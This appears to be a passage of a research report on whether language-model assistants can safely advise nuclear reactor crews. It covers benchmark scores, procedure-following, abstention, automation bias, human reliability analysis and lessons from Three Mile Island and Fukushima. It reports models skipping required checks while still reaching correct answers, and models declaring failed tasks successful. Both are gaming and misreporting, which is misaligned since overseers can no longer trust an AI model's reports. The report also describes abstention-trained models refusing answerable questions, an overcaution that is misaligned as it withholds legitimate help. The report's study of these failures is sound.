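The model was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters. It is not among the strongest models of 2026, but Hwang and colleagues chose it because it runs on one workstation with no network connection, and many utilities can't send plant documents to an outside company.

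They tried to improve the model in two ways. One was fine-tuning (further training on specialised material), using 3,577 questions from the NRC's question banks, each with a worked explanation written by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. The other was retrieval, which added up to four passages from seven US Department of Energy training handbooks to each question. A third version of the model also had retrieved passages in its training examples. The table gives the share of all 697 questions answered correctly, with the number of papers passed in brackets.

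| Model | No retrieval | Fixed-size passages | Passages split at headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.94% (0) | 62.27% (0) | 64.56% (0) |
| Fine-tuned | 75.61% (4) | 79.77% (8) | 77.62% (5) |
| Fine-tuned with retrieved passages | Not applicable | 77.47% (5) | 75.47% (4) |

The original model scored 51.94%, compared with about 25% for guessing, and passed none of the 14 papers. The best configuration scored 79.77% and passed 8. Fine-tuning contributed more than retrieval did. The 95% confidence interval for the best score is 76.6% to 82.6%, so this configuration's true score could be above or below the pass mark.

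Hwang and colleagues removed training questions whose text matched an exam question, but some close variants remained. When they excluded 93 exam questions that resembled training questions, the best score changed only slightly, to 79.80%, so leaked answers seem unlikely to explain the improvement.

The best way to split the handbooks changed after fine-tuning. The fixed-size method cuts the text into 1,000-character passages, each overlapping the next by 200 characters. The other method follows the headings and keeps each section whole. The original model did better with whole sections, and the fine-tuned models did better with fixed-size passages. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the original model needed a complete account of a topic, while the fine-tuned models already knew the topic and needed only the deciding fact, which overlapping passages are more likely to include because they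 repeat parts of the text. They didn't test this explanation. The differences are only about two points, and they trained each version once, so another training run might shrink or reverse them. Still, a plant that replaced its model could not assume that its old retrieval settings were still the best.

The best configuration overall scored 68.38% on the 136 questions with a figure, compared with 82.53% on the rest. The original model, without retrieval, did slightly better on the figure questions, at 71.32%. This weakness matters because control-room documents are full of charts and piping diagrams, and an average score would not show it.

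The exam had no questions on emergency operating procedures, technical specifications or plant-specific rules. Human candidates face those in a separate written exam for their own site and in an operating test. The multiple-choice format also rules out several of the seven errors, because a model choosing between four printed answers can't invent a valve instruction or quote an old revision. The result is evidence that a modest model can learn most of the physics an operator needs, but it gives almost no information about whether the model would state the limit in step 7 correctly.

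### Stronger models on nuclear questions

Larger models score about the same on a different test. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 78.4% correctly, GPT-5.4 78.9% and the open model gpt-oss-120B 79.2%. On the 206 questions with numerical answers, they scored 66.5%, 72.3% and 79.1%, respectively.

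These scores may understate the models' ability. The instructions were to answer without written reasoning, and an older language model generated many of the questions. Some questions are also incomplete. One sample question is how much natural uranium it takes to make fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235, and the listed answer is 200 kg. The true answer depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which the question doesn't state. Four quite different models all scored close to 80% on the true-or-false questions, perhaps partly because some of those questions are faulty.

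The marking was also lenient because a number within 15% of the reference answer counted as correct. If the correct limit was 30%, an answer of 26% would have passed. In step 7, that error would leave the pump off when the level was steady at 28%.

In February 2025, Mapes and colleagues asked OpenAI's newest models six questions about the exact design pressure of containment buildings at different plants. o1-pro and o3-mini-high each got two right. With "deep research" switched on, which lets a model spend about eight minutes searching and checking, o1-pro got four and o3-mini-high got all six. But o3-mini-high gave wrong answers when the researchers reworded one question to ask for the pressure "in psig", the unit it had already been using. Six questions are too few for a reliable rate, and these models are now nearly two years old. Newer models are still worth testing for sensitivity to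 wording, because operators under pressure will phrase the same question in different ways.

Retrieval didn't always help in these tests. On 450 questions drawn from Farley's application, AiVA averaged 58.7 out of 100 without retrieval and 46.3 with passages chosen by a model from Atomic Canyon's FERMI family, which NIVA uses. The plant documents searched may not have contained many of the answers, so this is weak evidence about FERMI, but it does suggest that irrelevant passages can make a model's answers worse.

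Specialists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran into similar problems in May 2025, when 14 teams spent a day using leading models for nuclear research. Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* that the models produced useful drafts and literature reviews, along with some wrong parameter values and incorrect citations. They did not count how often these errors occurred.

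### Following a long procedure

The best evidence on how well models follow written steps comes from tests on business procedures. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 1,800 tasks, such as classifying dangerous goods and inspecting aircraft, each with written instructions and software tools. The paper's two agent designs completed 27% and 48% of tasks on average. Models have improved since, and *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) cites later results on the same benchmark of 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

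Schabert and Peters also checked, in 15,475 trials with four open models, whether a model had done the work behind a correct answer. In one procedure, for verifying a business customer, each model had skipped the required checks in between 31% and 49% of its correct answers. The figure for the strongest model was 48%. An assistant that behaved this way could tell the crew to start the standby pump without having read the level. It might be right on most days, and a test that marked only the final answer would not reveal the skipped check.

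*From Language to Action* (2026), a robotics study, similarly found that models sometimes judged that a task had succeeded when the simulator showed that it had failed. In a plant procedure, the equivalent error would be an assistant judging that a condition had been met when it had not.

As a remedy, Schabert and Peters had their software give the model one step at a time, instead of the whole procedure, and wait for a result before releasing the next. Across all the procedures, the share of trials in which the model answered correctly without doing the required work fell from 2.1–4.5% to 0.2–0.3%. Part of this improvement is built into the method, since the model can't reach the end without reporting on each step.

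The measure of "following the procedure" was also generous, because it counted any run in which the model used at least half of the expected tools. Under a stricter measure that required every tool, two of the four models did slightly worse with the step-by-step method. The method also lowered the three larger models' accuracy by 2.5 to 4.7 points, probably because they could no longer look ahead or notice a mistake in the procedure itself. That loss may be acceptable in a control room, where crews already work one step at a time and a supervisor with the full document can look ahead.

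How a procedure is written also makes a large difference. The model DeepSeek V3.2 went from 61% to 83% after researchers rewrote the instructions with explicit requirements, exact thresholds and rules for unusual cases. Nuclear procedures are already closer to the rewritten version, so the poor early results on loosely worded business documents may overstate the difficulty. But the business tasks had no alarms and no readings that changed partway through, which could make plant work harder.

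A task's length can itself make the task harder. GPT-5.4 completed 11.53% of the very long, repetitive computer tasks in *OS-Marathon* (2026) from start to finish, while people completed 82.62%. Operating a computer without help is harder than reading out the next step, so this figure is a poor guide to the error rate of an assistant that only gives advice.

### When the documents are silent

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured how often models decline questions that their documents can't answer. It gave 27 models the March 2025 version of the online manual for the computer game Minecraft, then asked 300 questions about later additions to the game, mixed with 700 that the manual could answer.

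On average, the models responded that they lacked the answer to 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without the manual and 56.4% with retrieval. When the researchers let the models request up to two more rounds of searching, the figure fell to 46.4%, and accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed. The extra searches seem to have returned passages that looked relevant enough for a model to attempt an answer. Larger and newer models were not significantly better at declining to answer.

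Some models denied that the new item existed. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, one replied that it was not a recognised item and so gave 0 points, when the correct figure was 4. The same error could occur at a plant. If engineers install a valve and the assistant's document index predates it, the assistant might tell an operator that the valve does not exist.

A game manual is very different from a plant's controlled documents, and the prompt didn't warn the models that newer items might exist. Clearer instructions may help. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), researchers told models to reply "No answer" when the supplied text lacked the evidence. Three model families scored above 0.88 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. One of them, Llama 3.1, still misjudged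 about one question in six when given several passages.

Developers can also train a model to decline questions it can't answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small model that, after such training, handled unanswerable questions better than much larger models. But a model trained this way may also start to decline questions it could have answered. Thakur and colleagues found this trade-off in all three such models they tested, including Abstain-R1. One model's rate of correct refusals rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Operators would probably stop consulting an assistant that declined more than half of the questions it had the documents to answer.

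The only nuclear evidence on this point comes from Lim and colleagues. They report that the assistant on their Texas test rig requested more information when a situation was ambiguous, but they don't say how often.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that an assistant gets each step right with probability p and that errors in different steps are independent. The chance of at least one error in n steps is:

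P = 1 − pⁿ

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of at least one error in 30 steps is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. At 99.9% accuracy, it is about 3%. To reduce it to 1%, the assistant would need about 99.97% accuracy, which is roughly one error in every 3,000 steps. Proving such a low error rate would take a very large number of tests.

The exam scores can't go into this formula. A model that gets one physics question in five wrong won't necessarily get one procedure step in five wrong, especially if software copies the steps from an approved file.

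In practice, errors are not independent, because one cause can spoil many steps. If the assistant opens the wrong procedure, every instruction after that may be wrong. An assistant that gets all 30 steps wrong in one run out of every 100, and makes no errors in the other 99, still averages 99% accuracy per step. Its chance of an error in any given run is 1%, rather than the 26% it would be if errors were independent. But when it fails, the crew gets 30 wrong instructions that are consistent with each other, instead of one that looks out of place.

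Early mistakes can also make later ones more likely. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) tracked agents through a multi-stage scientific calculation and found that the overall success rate was the product of the pass rates for each stage, each measured given that the earlier stages had gone well. In 30 runs by a single GPT-5 agent, 17 passed, one produced an obvious error and 12 produced silent errors, with no visible sign of a problem. A developer who tests each procedure step separately could miss the effect of earlier mistakes. The single agent in the Korean reactor experiment lost track of constraints as its conversation grew, so 99% accuracy on isolated steps might mean more than a 26% chance of error over a full procedure.

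Errors also cluster by subject. Hwang and colleagues' best configuration scored 68% on the 2015 boiling-water paper, more than 11 points below its average for that reactor type. The original model scored less than 4 points below its own average, so the paper was probably not unusually hard. More likely, the fine-tuning material covered that paper's topics poorly. An assistant with a gap like this could perform well for months and then make several errors during one unfamiliar event.

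### Human crews also err

An assistant's error rates should be compared with those of people, who also skip steps and misread instruments. The classic source for human error rates is the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. The handbook estimates that someone who ticks off each written instruction has a 0.1% chance of omitting an item from a list of up to ten, and a 0.3% chance for a longer list. Without ticking off, the estimates rise to 0.3% and 1%. The estimated chance of misreading is about 0.1% for a digital display and about 0.3% for an analogue meter.

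These are estimates for one person before anyone else checks the work. They rest heavily on expert judgement, and Swain and Guttmann allow for a true value about three times higher or lower. The NRC published a newer human error handbook in 2025, and a full comparison should use its data.

At an omission rate of 0.3% per step, a person working alone would have about a 9% chance of omitting something in 30 steps. None of the tests described here shows an assistant reaching 99.9% accuracy on nuclear procedure steps. Even at that accuracy, comparing the assistant's lower error rate with the person's would be misleading, because the operator would still have to read the instrument and turn the right switch. The assistant's errors would add to the crew's unless it also prevented some of theirs.

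If the crew's rate stayed at 0.3% per step and the assistant added 0.1%, the chance of at least one error in 30 steps would rise from about 9% to 11%, assuming errors are independent and nobody catches them. If the assistant also halved the crew's omissions by keeping their place in the procedure, the chance would fall to about 7%. The useful comparison is therefore between the same crew's error rates with and without the assistant. It should also include a conventional computerised procedure, which can keep the crew's place too.

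A model could pose more risk than an operator even if both made errors at the same rate. An operator who misremembers a limit affects one shift at one plant, but a model that misstates the limit because of a gap in its training could do so at every plant that uses it.

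## Whether operators catch a wrong instruction

US regulations require licensed people to work a reactor's controls, so at least one operator would normally have to follow an assistant's wrong instruction before it could affect the plant. How often operators would catch the error is unknown. No published experiment appears to have given a licensed crew wrong advice from a language model. The closest evidence comes from doctors, pilots and missile crews, and from a few nuclear simulator studies of older software.

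### What the regulations require

The main rules are in section 50.54 of the federal regulations on nuclear plants, which the government publishes online in the eCFR:

- Apart from a few exceptions, such as supervised trainees, only a licensed operator or senior operator may manipulate the controls. The regulations define these as the mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's reactivity or power.
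- Anyone who works other equipment that may affect reactor power needs the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls.
- The people who direct the operators' licensed work must hold senior operator licences.
- Unless the reactor is in cold shutdown or refuelling, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls.

Part 53, the NRC's new framework for advanced reactors, has a matching rule on who may manipulate the controls. In the eCFR, that rule also covers "generally licensed" reactor operators.

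These rules prevent a licensee from putting a program in charge of the crew, but they don't cover where a senior operator's instructions come from. If a supervisor read out an assistant's wrong limit for step 7 and an operator left the pump off because of it, both would have complied with section 50.54. They would, however, have unknowingly broken a separate requirement to follow approved procedures.

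### Authority without a real check

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), a paper on automation and nuclear weapons, points out that people made the final decision to fire in both cases, but they trusted wrong signals from an automated radar system. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews.

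Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, puts much of the blame on training that gave too little attention to checking targets independently. The paper is mainly about regulators who use AI to review documents, but it also collects experiments from faster-moving work. In one set of cockpit simulations, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying they would not. A plant would therefore learn little by asking its operators whether they would follow a doubtful instruction.

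According to Stein, teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable for the outcome made fewer errors, but simply complying with procedures did not give the same protection. A peer check can therefore fail if the second operator and the supervisor each assume that the other has already compared the assistant's answer with the approved text.

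### Why people check less

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice when better evidence is available, as when an operator leaves the pump off because the assistant gave a limit of 20%. An operator who overlooks a rising temperature because the assistant hasn't mentioned it makes an error of omission.

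Complacency is the related habit of monitoring a system less closely because it usually works. Nuclear researchers worried about it in the 1980s. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes work by Knee and Schryver, who thought consistently reliable machines could encourage "blind reliance", in which operators accept a machine's actions without questioning their purpose.

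An assistant could also weaken situation awareness, the crew's understanding of what the plant is doing and where it is heading. A supervisor with the full procedure can see what the next few steps are meant to achieve. Someone who receives one step at a time might carry out each one correctly and still lose that overview. However, as the previous section described, the language model skipped fewer checks when it received one step at a time. The system could avoid this conflict by giving the model one step at a time while showing the crew the whole page.

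Skills also decline when people stop using them. Stein's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand, and their actions were wrong for recovering the aircraft. The accident had several causes, and Stein warns against reducing it to automation bias, but it shows how hard it can be to take over suddenly from automation that has worked well for hours.

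Conversation may make some of these problems worse. A language model gives reasons for its answer and can sound equally confident whether the answer is right or wrong. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory. One of those papers, a meta-analysis, found that people's trust in AI depended partly on its perceived personality, human-likeness and reputation, as well as on its performance. Operators could therefore trust a pleasant assistant more than its accuracy justifies. Yamani and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied trust in language models under the particular risks of nuclear operations.

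The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators discuss how operators may trust an AI system too little or too much in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Operators currently trust their panels for good reason, the regulators write. The instruments are predictable, operators can memorise the logic circuits behind them, and comparing one instrument with another usually exposes a fault. Many AI systems reveal little about how they reach an output. Some operators may therefore second-guess everything the system does. Others may assume that it is always right and stop monitoring it, until "the human is no longer an effective backup to the AI system".

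Too little trust is also a problem, because an operator who has seen an assistant make several mistakes might ignore it when it correctly reports that a valve is in the wrong position. The paper recommends finding a level of trust between too much and too little, but it sets no requirements and gives no way to measure that level.

### Studies in nuclear simulators

The strongest evidence against assuming that operators will become complacent comes from Jamieson and Skraaning (2020). They tested the "lumberjack" model, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. It predicts that the more work automation does, the better people perform in routine conditions and the worse they perform when it fails. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the predicted trade-off did not apply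 to such complex work.

Critics replied that the study measured situation awareness by operators' own ratings and might have been too small to detect the effect. It also examined automated procedure work, so it can't show how well a crew would notice a wrong limit in a conversational answer. Even so, the result is a good reason to be careful with findings from laboratory volunteers.

Idaho National Laboratory's Computerized Operator Support System is closer to an assistant. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues explain in *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (2017) that it detects and diagnoses faults, predicts how the plant will behave and recommends actions without a language model. Grelle, Lew and colleagues describe an assessment with two licensed crews in a full-scale simulator in *Computerized Operator Support System and Human Performance* (2017).

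A test with two crews can reveal an awkward display, but it can't establish how often crews would follow bad advice. If researchers gave each crew one wrong recommendation and both crews rejected it, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Crews can also have trouble when the approved procedures don't fit the situation. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (Andersen et al., 2018) re-analysed simulator sessions in which five licensed crews faced emergencies that their procedures did not fully cover. It found signs of bias in the operators' decisions and examined how the procedures might contribute. Crews learn to rely on written steps, and usually they should. They might rely on an assistant's answers in the same way if those answers looked like procedure steps, even though they had not been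 through the same review.

A simulation of a process-control task outside the nuclear industry shows more clearly what happens when the aid itself is wrong. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let participants get used to an aid that worked correctly before it failed for the first time, either by giving no advice or by giving wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of their diagnoses much more than missing advice did. This supports the earlier case for having an assistant refuse when its sources are inadequate, because a crew that gets no answer at least knows it has to look for one.

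The shortage of nuclear data extends beyond AI. In a research letter, the NRC acknowledged that much of its human-factors guidance rests on research from fields such as aviation and defence, operating experience, and only a limited number of nuclear experiments.

### Professionals given wrong advice

Medicine has the largest body of controlled experiments, many of which predate today's language models. Stein describes a randomised study in which clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 when the advice came with an explanation. The difference between those two losses was not statistically significant, so the explanations did not clearly help clinicians spot the bad advice.

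In a separate test, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48% when they used a system that researchers had manipulated to give wrong interpretations. Stein also reports that in 6% to 11% of cases across several studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing automated advice.

Explanations written by a language model can make wrong advice more persuasive. The health-technology site DHInsights describes a diagnosis experiment that compared such explanations with an AI answer alone. When the AI was right, the explanations improved participants' accuracy by 13.4%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% without one. The explanations often made participants more confident, whether or not the AI was right.

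If those gains and losses are on the same scale, an AI with explanations would improve average accuracy if it was right more than about 61% of the time. Almost any assistant worth installing would meet that standard, so a rise in average performance is weak evidence of safety in a control room, where one persuasive wrong answer could outweigh many small improvements.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group that received correct recommendations. The training didn't prevent the errors from lowering scores,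 but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether training reduced the effect.

Explanations may still help with some problems. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty*, participants diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI aid. They performed worse when the diagnosis was highly uncertain, but more detailed explanations reduced this drop in performance. A highly uncertain diagnosis is a different problem from an assistant that sounds certain but is wrong.

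Reactor crews have several advantages over the people in these trials. An operator can check a limit given by the assistant against the printed step in seconds, whereas doctors judging a written case usually have no approved document that contains the right answer. Crews also work in teams, practise together in simulators and can read the instruments themselves.

Other differences could make operators less likely than the doctors to catch a wrong instruction. Half of the recommendations given to one group of doctors in Pakistan contained errors, so they had several chances to become suspicious. Operators might go months without seeing an error, and they may have less time during an accident. The medical experiments make it hard to argue that a licence and good training are enough to stop people from following wrong advice, but their percentages should not be used in a nuclear risk calculation.

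### A more accurate assistant can leave the same risk

The number of wrong instructions that reach the plant depends on two things, the assistant's error rate e and the share of its errors that the crew catches, c:

residual error rate = e × (1 − c)

These invented figures show how the two can offset each other.

| Assistant | Wrong answers per 10,000 | Share caught | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
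| Less accurate, checked carefully | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| More accurate, checked carefully | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| More accurate, checked half-heartedly | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| More accurate, rarely checked | 10 | 20% | 8 |

Cutting an assistant's error rate from one in 100 answers to one in 1,000 does not make the plant safer if the improvement causes the crew's catch rate to fall from 95% to 50%. In both cases, the crew misses five errors in every 10,000 answers. If the catch rate falls below 50%, the more accurate assistant is more dangerous.

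Such a fall is plausible because each crew would seldom receive a wrong instruction. Suppose each crew asks for 200 instructions a year. If one instruction in 100 is wrong, a crew receives about two wrong instructions a year. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it receives about one every five years, and some operators might change jobs before they ever see one.

As an assistant becomes more accurate, its remaining errors may be harder for operators to spot. Developers will probably remove the obvious ones first, such as an instruction to open a valve that the plant doesn't have. A wrong limit, such as 20% instead of 30%, looks like any other limit. A licensee therefore can't assume that the catch rate it measured with an early version applies to a more accurate replacement.

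### How human reliability analysis treats dependence

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at particular tasks, so that engineers can include those failures in a plant's risk calculation. It has a standard way of handling checks that are less independent than they look. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Swain and Guttmann's handbook, uses five levels of dependence to adjust the chance that a later action fails according to the influence of an earlier one (Yang and Park, 2026, *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*).

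Suppose a person checking independently would miss 5% of errors (N = 0.05). The last column assumes that the assistant gives 100 wrong answers in every 10,000.

| Dependence | Chance of a miss, given the earlier failure | With N = 0.05 | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5% | 5 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 10% | 10 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 19% | 19 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 53% | 53 |
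| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

Analysts choose the level of dependence by judging how closely the two actions are connected, for example in time, place and the people involved. A second operator who reads the controlled procedure at another desk might have low dependence on the assistant. One who reads the same answer over the supervisor's shoulder could have high or complete dependence, because the wrong limit is the only one either has seen.

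For the same reason, adding people helps less than it seems to. Two independent checkers who each miss 5% of errors would together miss one in 400 wrong answers. If the second checker is highly dependent on the first, they would miss about one in 38.

THERP's levels describe how one human failure influences another, so applying them to an assistant extends the method. The NRC's newer approach has a similar gap. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. One wrong answer from the assistant could affect several of these. If it reported the level as 34% and steady, the crew might fail to detect the problem, misunderstand the plant's condition and decide to leave the pump off.

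The accompanying guidance on dependence (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) covers cases where one human failure makes another more likely. The NRC invited public comments on it in November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). To use either method for an assistant, an analyst would probably need to treat a wrong answer as a separate event and then estimate the chance that the crew misses it. There is currently no good nuclear data for that estimate.

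### What could help crews catch more errors

The most direct remedy is to have someone read the approved text independently. In step 7, one operator could use the assistant while a second looked up the step in the controlled procedure before seeing the assistant's answer. This would expose a wrong limit or a missing caution. It would also expose a wrong procedure if the second operator checked the entry conditions.

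A second search removes much of the time the assistant saves. If the assistant displayed approved text exactly, the second operator would have less to check and could concentrate on whether it had chosen the right procedure and step.

Another option is to have operators state their judgement before they see any advice. The operator would report "24 per cent and falling, condition not met", and the assistant would then show its own assessment. Any disagreement would be obvious, and the operator would still be reading instruments and applying conditions, which helps to preserve both skills. But clinicians in the medical studies sometimes abandoned correct answers once they saw the advice, so this option would need a firm rule that the crew must consult the approved document whenever the two assessments disagree, whichever sounds more convincing.

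Remedies like this can also make people reject good advice, a risk that Yao discusses in a student thesis on AI-assisted decisions. Suppose a new routine raises the catch rate from 50% to 80% but also makes the crew reject 2% of correct answers. With 10 wrong answers in 10,000, the crew would catch three more errors but reject about 200 correct instructions. If rejecting an answer only means opening the procedure, this may be worthwhile during routine work, but less so when the crew needs to act quickly. Trials should report results for wrong and correct advice separately, because overall accuracy alone would hide this effect.

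The three regulators suggest that new systems may need to show their level of uncertainty and sound an alarm when their performance is questionable. In 2025, Yamani and colleagues were running experiments on colour-coded confidence levels, measuring operators' behaviour, trust and eye movements. They were extending the experiments to compare students with laboratory employees.

A confidence display helps only if it usually shows low confidence when the assistant is wrong. An assistant could quote an outdated limit word for word and still display a green high-confidence marker, which might stop an operator from checking the limit. Displaying facts that conventional software can establish, such as the procedure's revision number, would be safer.

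There is better evidence for training operators with deliberately faulty advice. Stein reports that letting pilots experience automation failures in training reduces automation bias more than only warning them about such failures, although some bias remains. Reactor crews already train in simulators, where an instructor could make the assistant omit a caution or give the limit from an old revision. In a similar exercise, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory asked licensed operators to handle scenarios in which some indicators gave false readings.

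The faults would need to be varied and unannounced. Crews that always met one wrong limit per session would learn to look for one wrong limit, and their catch rate in the simulator would be a poor guide to how often they catch errors on an ordinary night shift. Instructors should also include sessions in which all the advice is correct, to see whether crews have begun rejecting it.

Crews also need practice without the assistant. Section 50.54 requires each plant to run an operator requalification programme, and the licence conditions in the eCFR require operators to work a minimum number of shifts to keep a licence active. Those shifts count even if an assistant does part of the work, so an operator could meet the requirement for years without finding a procedure or evaluating a condition unaided. Plants could prevent this by holding some simulator sessions with the assistant switched off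 from the start, and others in which it fails halfway through a procedure and the crew has to find its place in the paper copy.

The NRC could make such practice compulsory when it revises its regulations. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of NRC slides from February, lists the operator licensing rules among those under revision and gives April 2026 as the estimated date for a proposed rule.

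## What changes in an emergency

A crew is most likely to want help during an accident, when alarms, phone calls and procedures all compete for its attention. But an accident can cut off the electrical power and accurate readings an assistant depends on, and create plant conditions unlike those its developers tested. No published experiment appears to have tested a language-model assistant with a crew during a simulated severe accident. The evidence below comes from the histories of two real accidents, an older display system, NRC rules and a few tests of chatbots on emergency questions.

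### Three Mile Island and misleading readings

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor coolant rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor tripped. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours before the crew shut a second valve in the same line.

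No instrument directly measured the water level over the core, so operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank partly filled with steam that keeps the rest of the coolant under pressure. Their training had led them to expect pressure and level to fall together in a leak. But with the valve at the top of the tank stuck open, the level rose while the reactor was losing water. They had also learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the emergency injection that would have kept the core covered, and about half of the core melted.

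| What the crew had | How they read it | What was true | What an assistant would have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light was off | The valve had closed | The light showed the command sent to the valve, not its position | "Valve closed", unless designers had labelled the signal correctly |
| High pressuriser level | The reactor had plenty of water | Coolant was boiling and escaping | The same level, plus a falling pressure that didn't fit it |
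| Question marks on the core temperature printout | An instrument fault | The printout couldn't show values above 700°F | The question marks |

The most useful clue needed only arithmetic. Water boils at a higher temperature when it is under more pressure, so the safety margin is:

margin to boiling = boiling temperature at the current pressure − coolant temperature

At about 1,350 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 582°F. The coolant reached those conditions within roughly six minutes, leaving no margin to boiling. Ordinary software could have calculated this from instruments that were working that morning. The NRC later required plants to display the margin and to show the relief valve's actual position.

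An assistant that quoted approved documents faithfully might have made the Three Mile Island accident worse. The presidential commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, found that the relevant procedures were confusing and that operators could read them as supporting what they did. Displaying a procedure word for word keeps the assistant from changing a limit, but it doesn't correct bad guidance in the procedure.

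A search of past events might have helped more. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, the level rose, and the operators cut back injection there too. That reactor was at low power, and the crew found the valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A search tool could have found the event only if its records included it and somebody thought to ask. Procedure writers with time to look in the months before the accident would have been much more likely to ask than operators at four in the morning with more than 100 alarms sounding.

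The accident also shows what symptom-based procedures were meant to fix. Under them, a low margin to boiling is enough reason to keep injecting water, even if nobody has recognised the leak. An assistant working from these procedures would need to make fewer diagnoses, but it would still need accurate readings.

### Several procedures at once

Many US pressurised-water plants rank six safety functions, starting with keeping the reactor shut down and cooling the core. During an emergency, someone, often the shift technical advisor, keeps checking all six using decision trees that assign each function a colour. If one turns red, the supervisor normally leaves the current procedure and starts the one for that function.

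Suppose the crew is on step 7 of the invented procedure when every steam generator loses its feedwater, and the safety function for reactor heat removal turns red. An assistant that moved on to step 8 would be following its procedure correctly but giving the crew the wrong instruction. To avoid this, software would have to repeat the priority check with fresh readings before displaying each step. Conventional code can do this check, and a language model would not improve it.

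Once the crew has restored the function, it has to return to the procedure it left, perhaps with a two-minute timer still running. Software can easily keep track of several timers and places in the procedures at once, which people find tedious. This is one of the better arguments for giving a crew electronic help in an emergency, and that help can come from computerised procedures as well as from a conversational assistant.

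### Fukushima Daiichi and the loss of power

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Emergency diesel generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of them, along with switchgear and batteries. The control room shared by Units 1 and 2 lost its lighting and nearly all its instruments. Workers collected batteries from vehicles and wired them to individual gauges.

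An assistant would have lost its readings at the same moment as the crew. If it ran on the plant's computers, it would also have lost power, and the crew could not have reached a remote service without a network. The plant's safety parameter display, an advisory screen described below, did fail. Control-room staff had to telephone readings to the site's emergency centre.

Ordinary availability figures are a poor guide to whether an assistant will work in an emergency. An assistant that works 99.9% of the year could still be unavailable in nearly every accident that begins with a loss of power.

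Even the readings that came back could be wrong. That evening, Unit 1's gauge showed water about 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel, but later analysis found that the fuel was already exposed. The gauge compared the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a reference column, a pipe that should always stay full. When heat boils water out of the column, the gauge reads too high. If the column loses two metres of water, the reading rises by about two metres even if the water level in the reactor hasn't changed.

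The reading falsely indicated that the fuel was covered. Someone would have had to type it into an assistant by hand, and most of the assistant's advice would then have relied on it. The assistant might have pointed out that rising radiation in the reactor building was inconsistent with covered fuel. The staff already had both pieces of information, but a reminder to compare them could still have been useful.

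Document search might have helped with venting, the release of gas to lower the pressure in the containment building. The plant's accident instructions assumed that operators could open the vent valves from the control room. Without power, staff went through drawings by torchlight to find out which valves they could open by hand. An assistant on a battery-powered laptop, with the drawings stored locally, could have shortened that search. But current models are weak at interpreting drawings, as the exam results on questions with figures showed.

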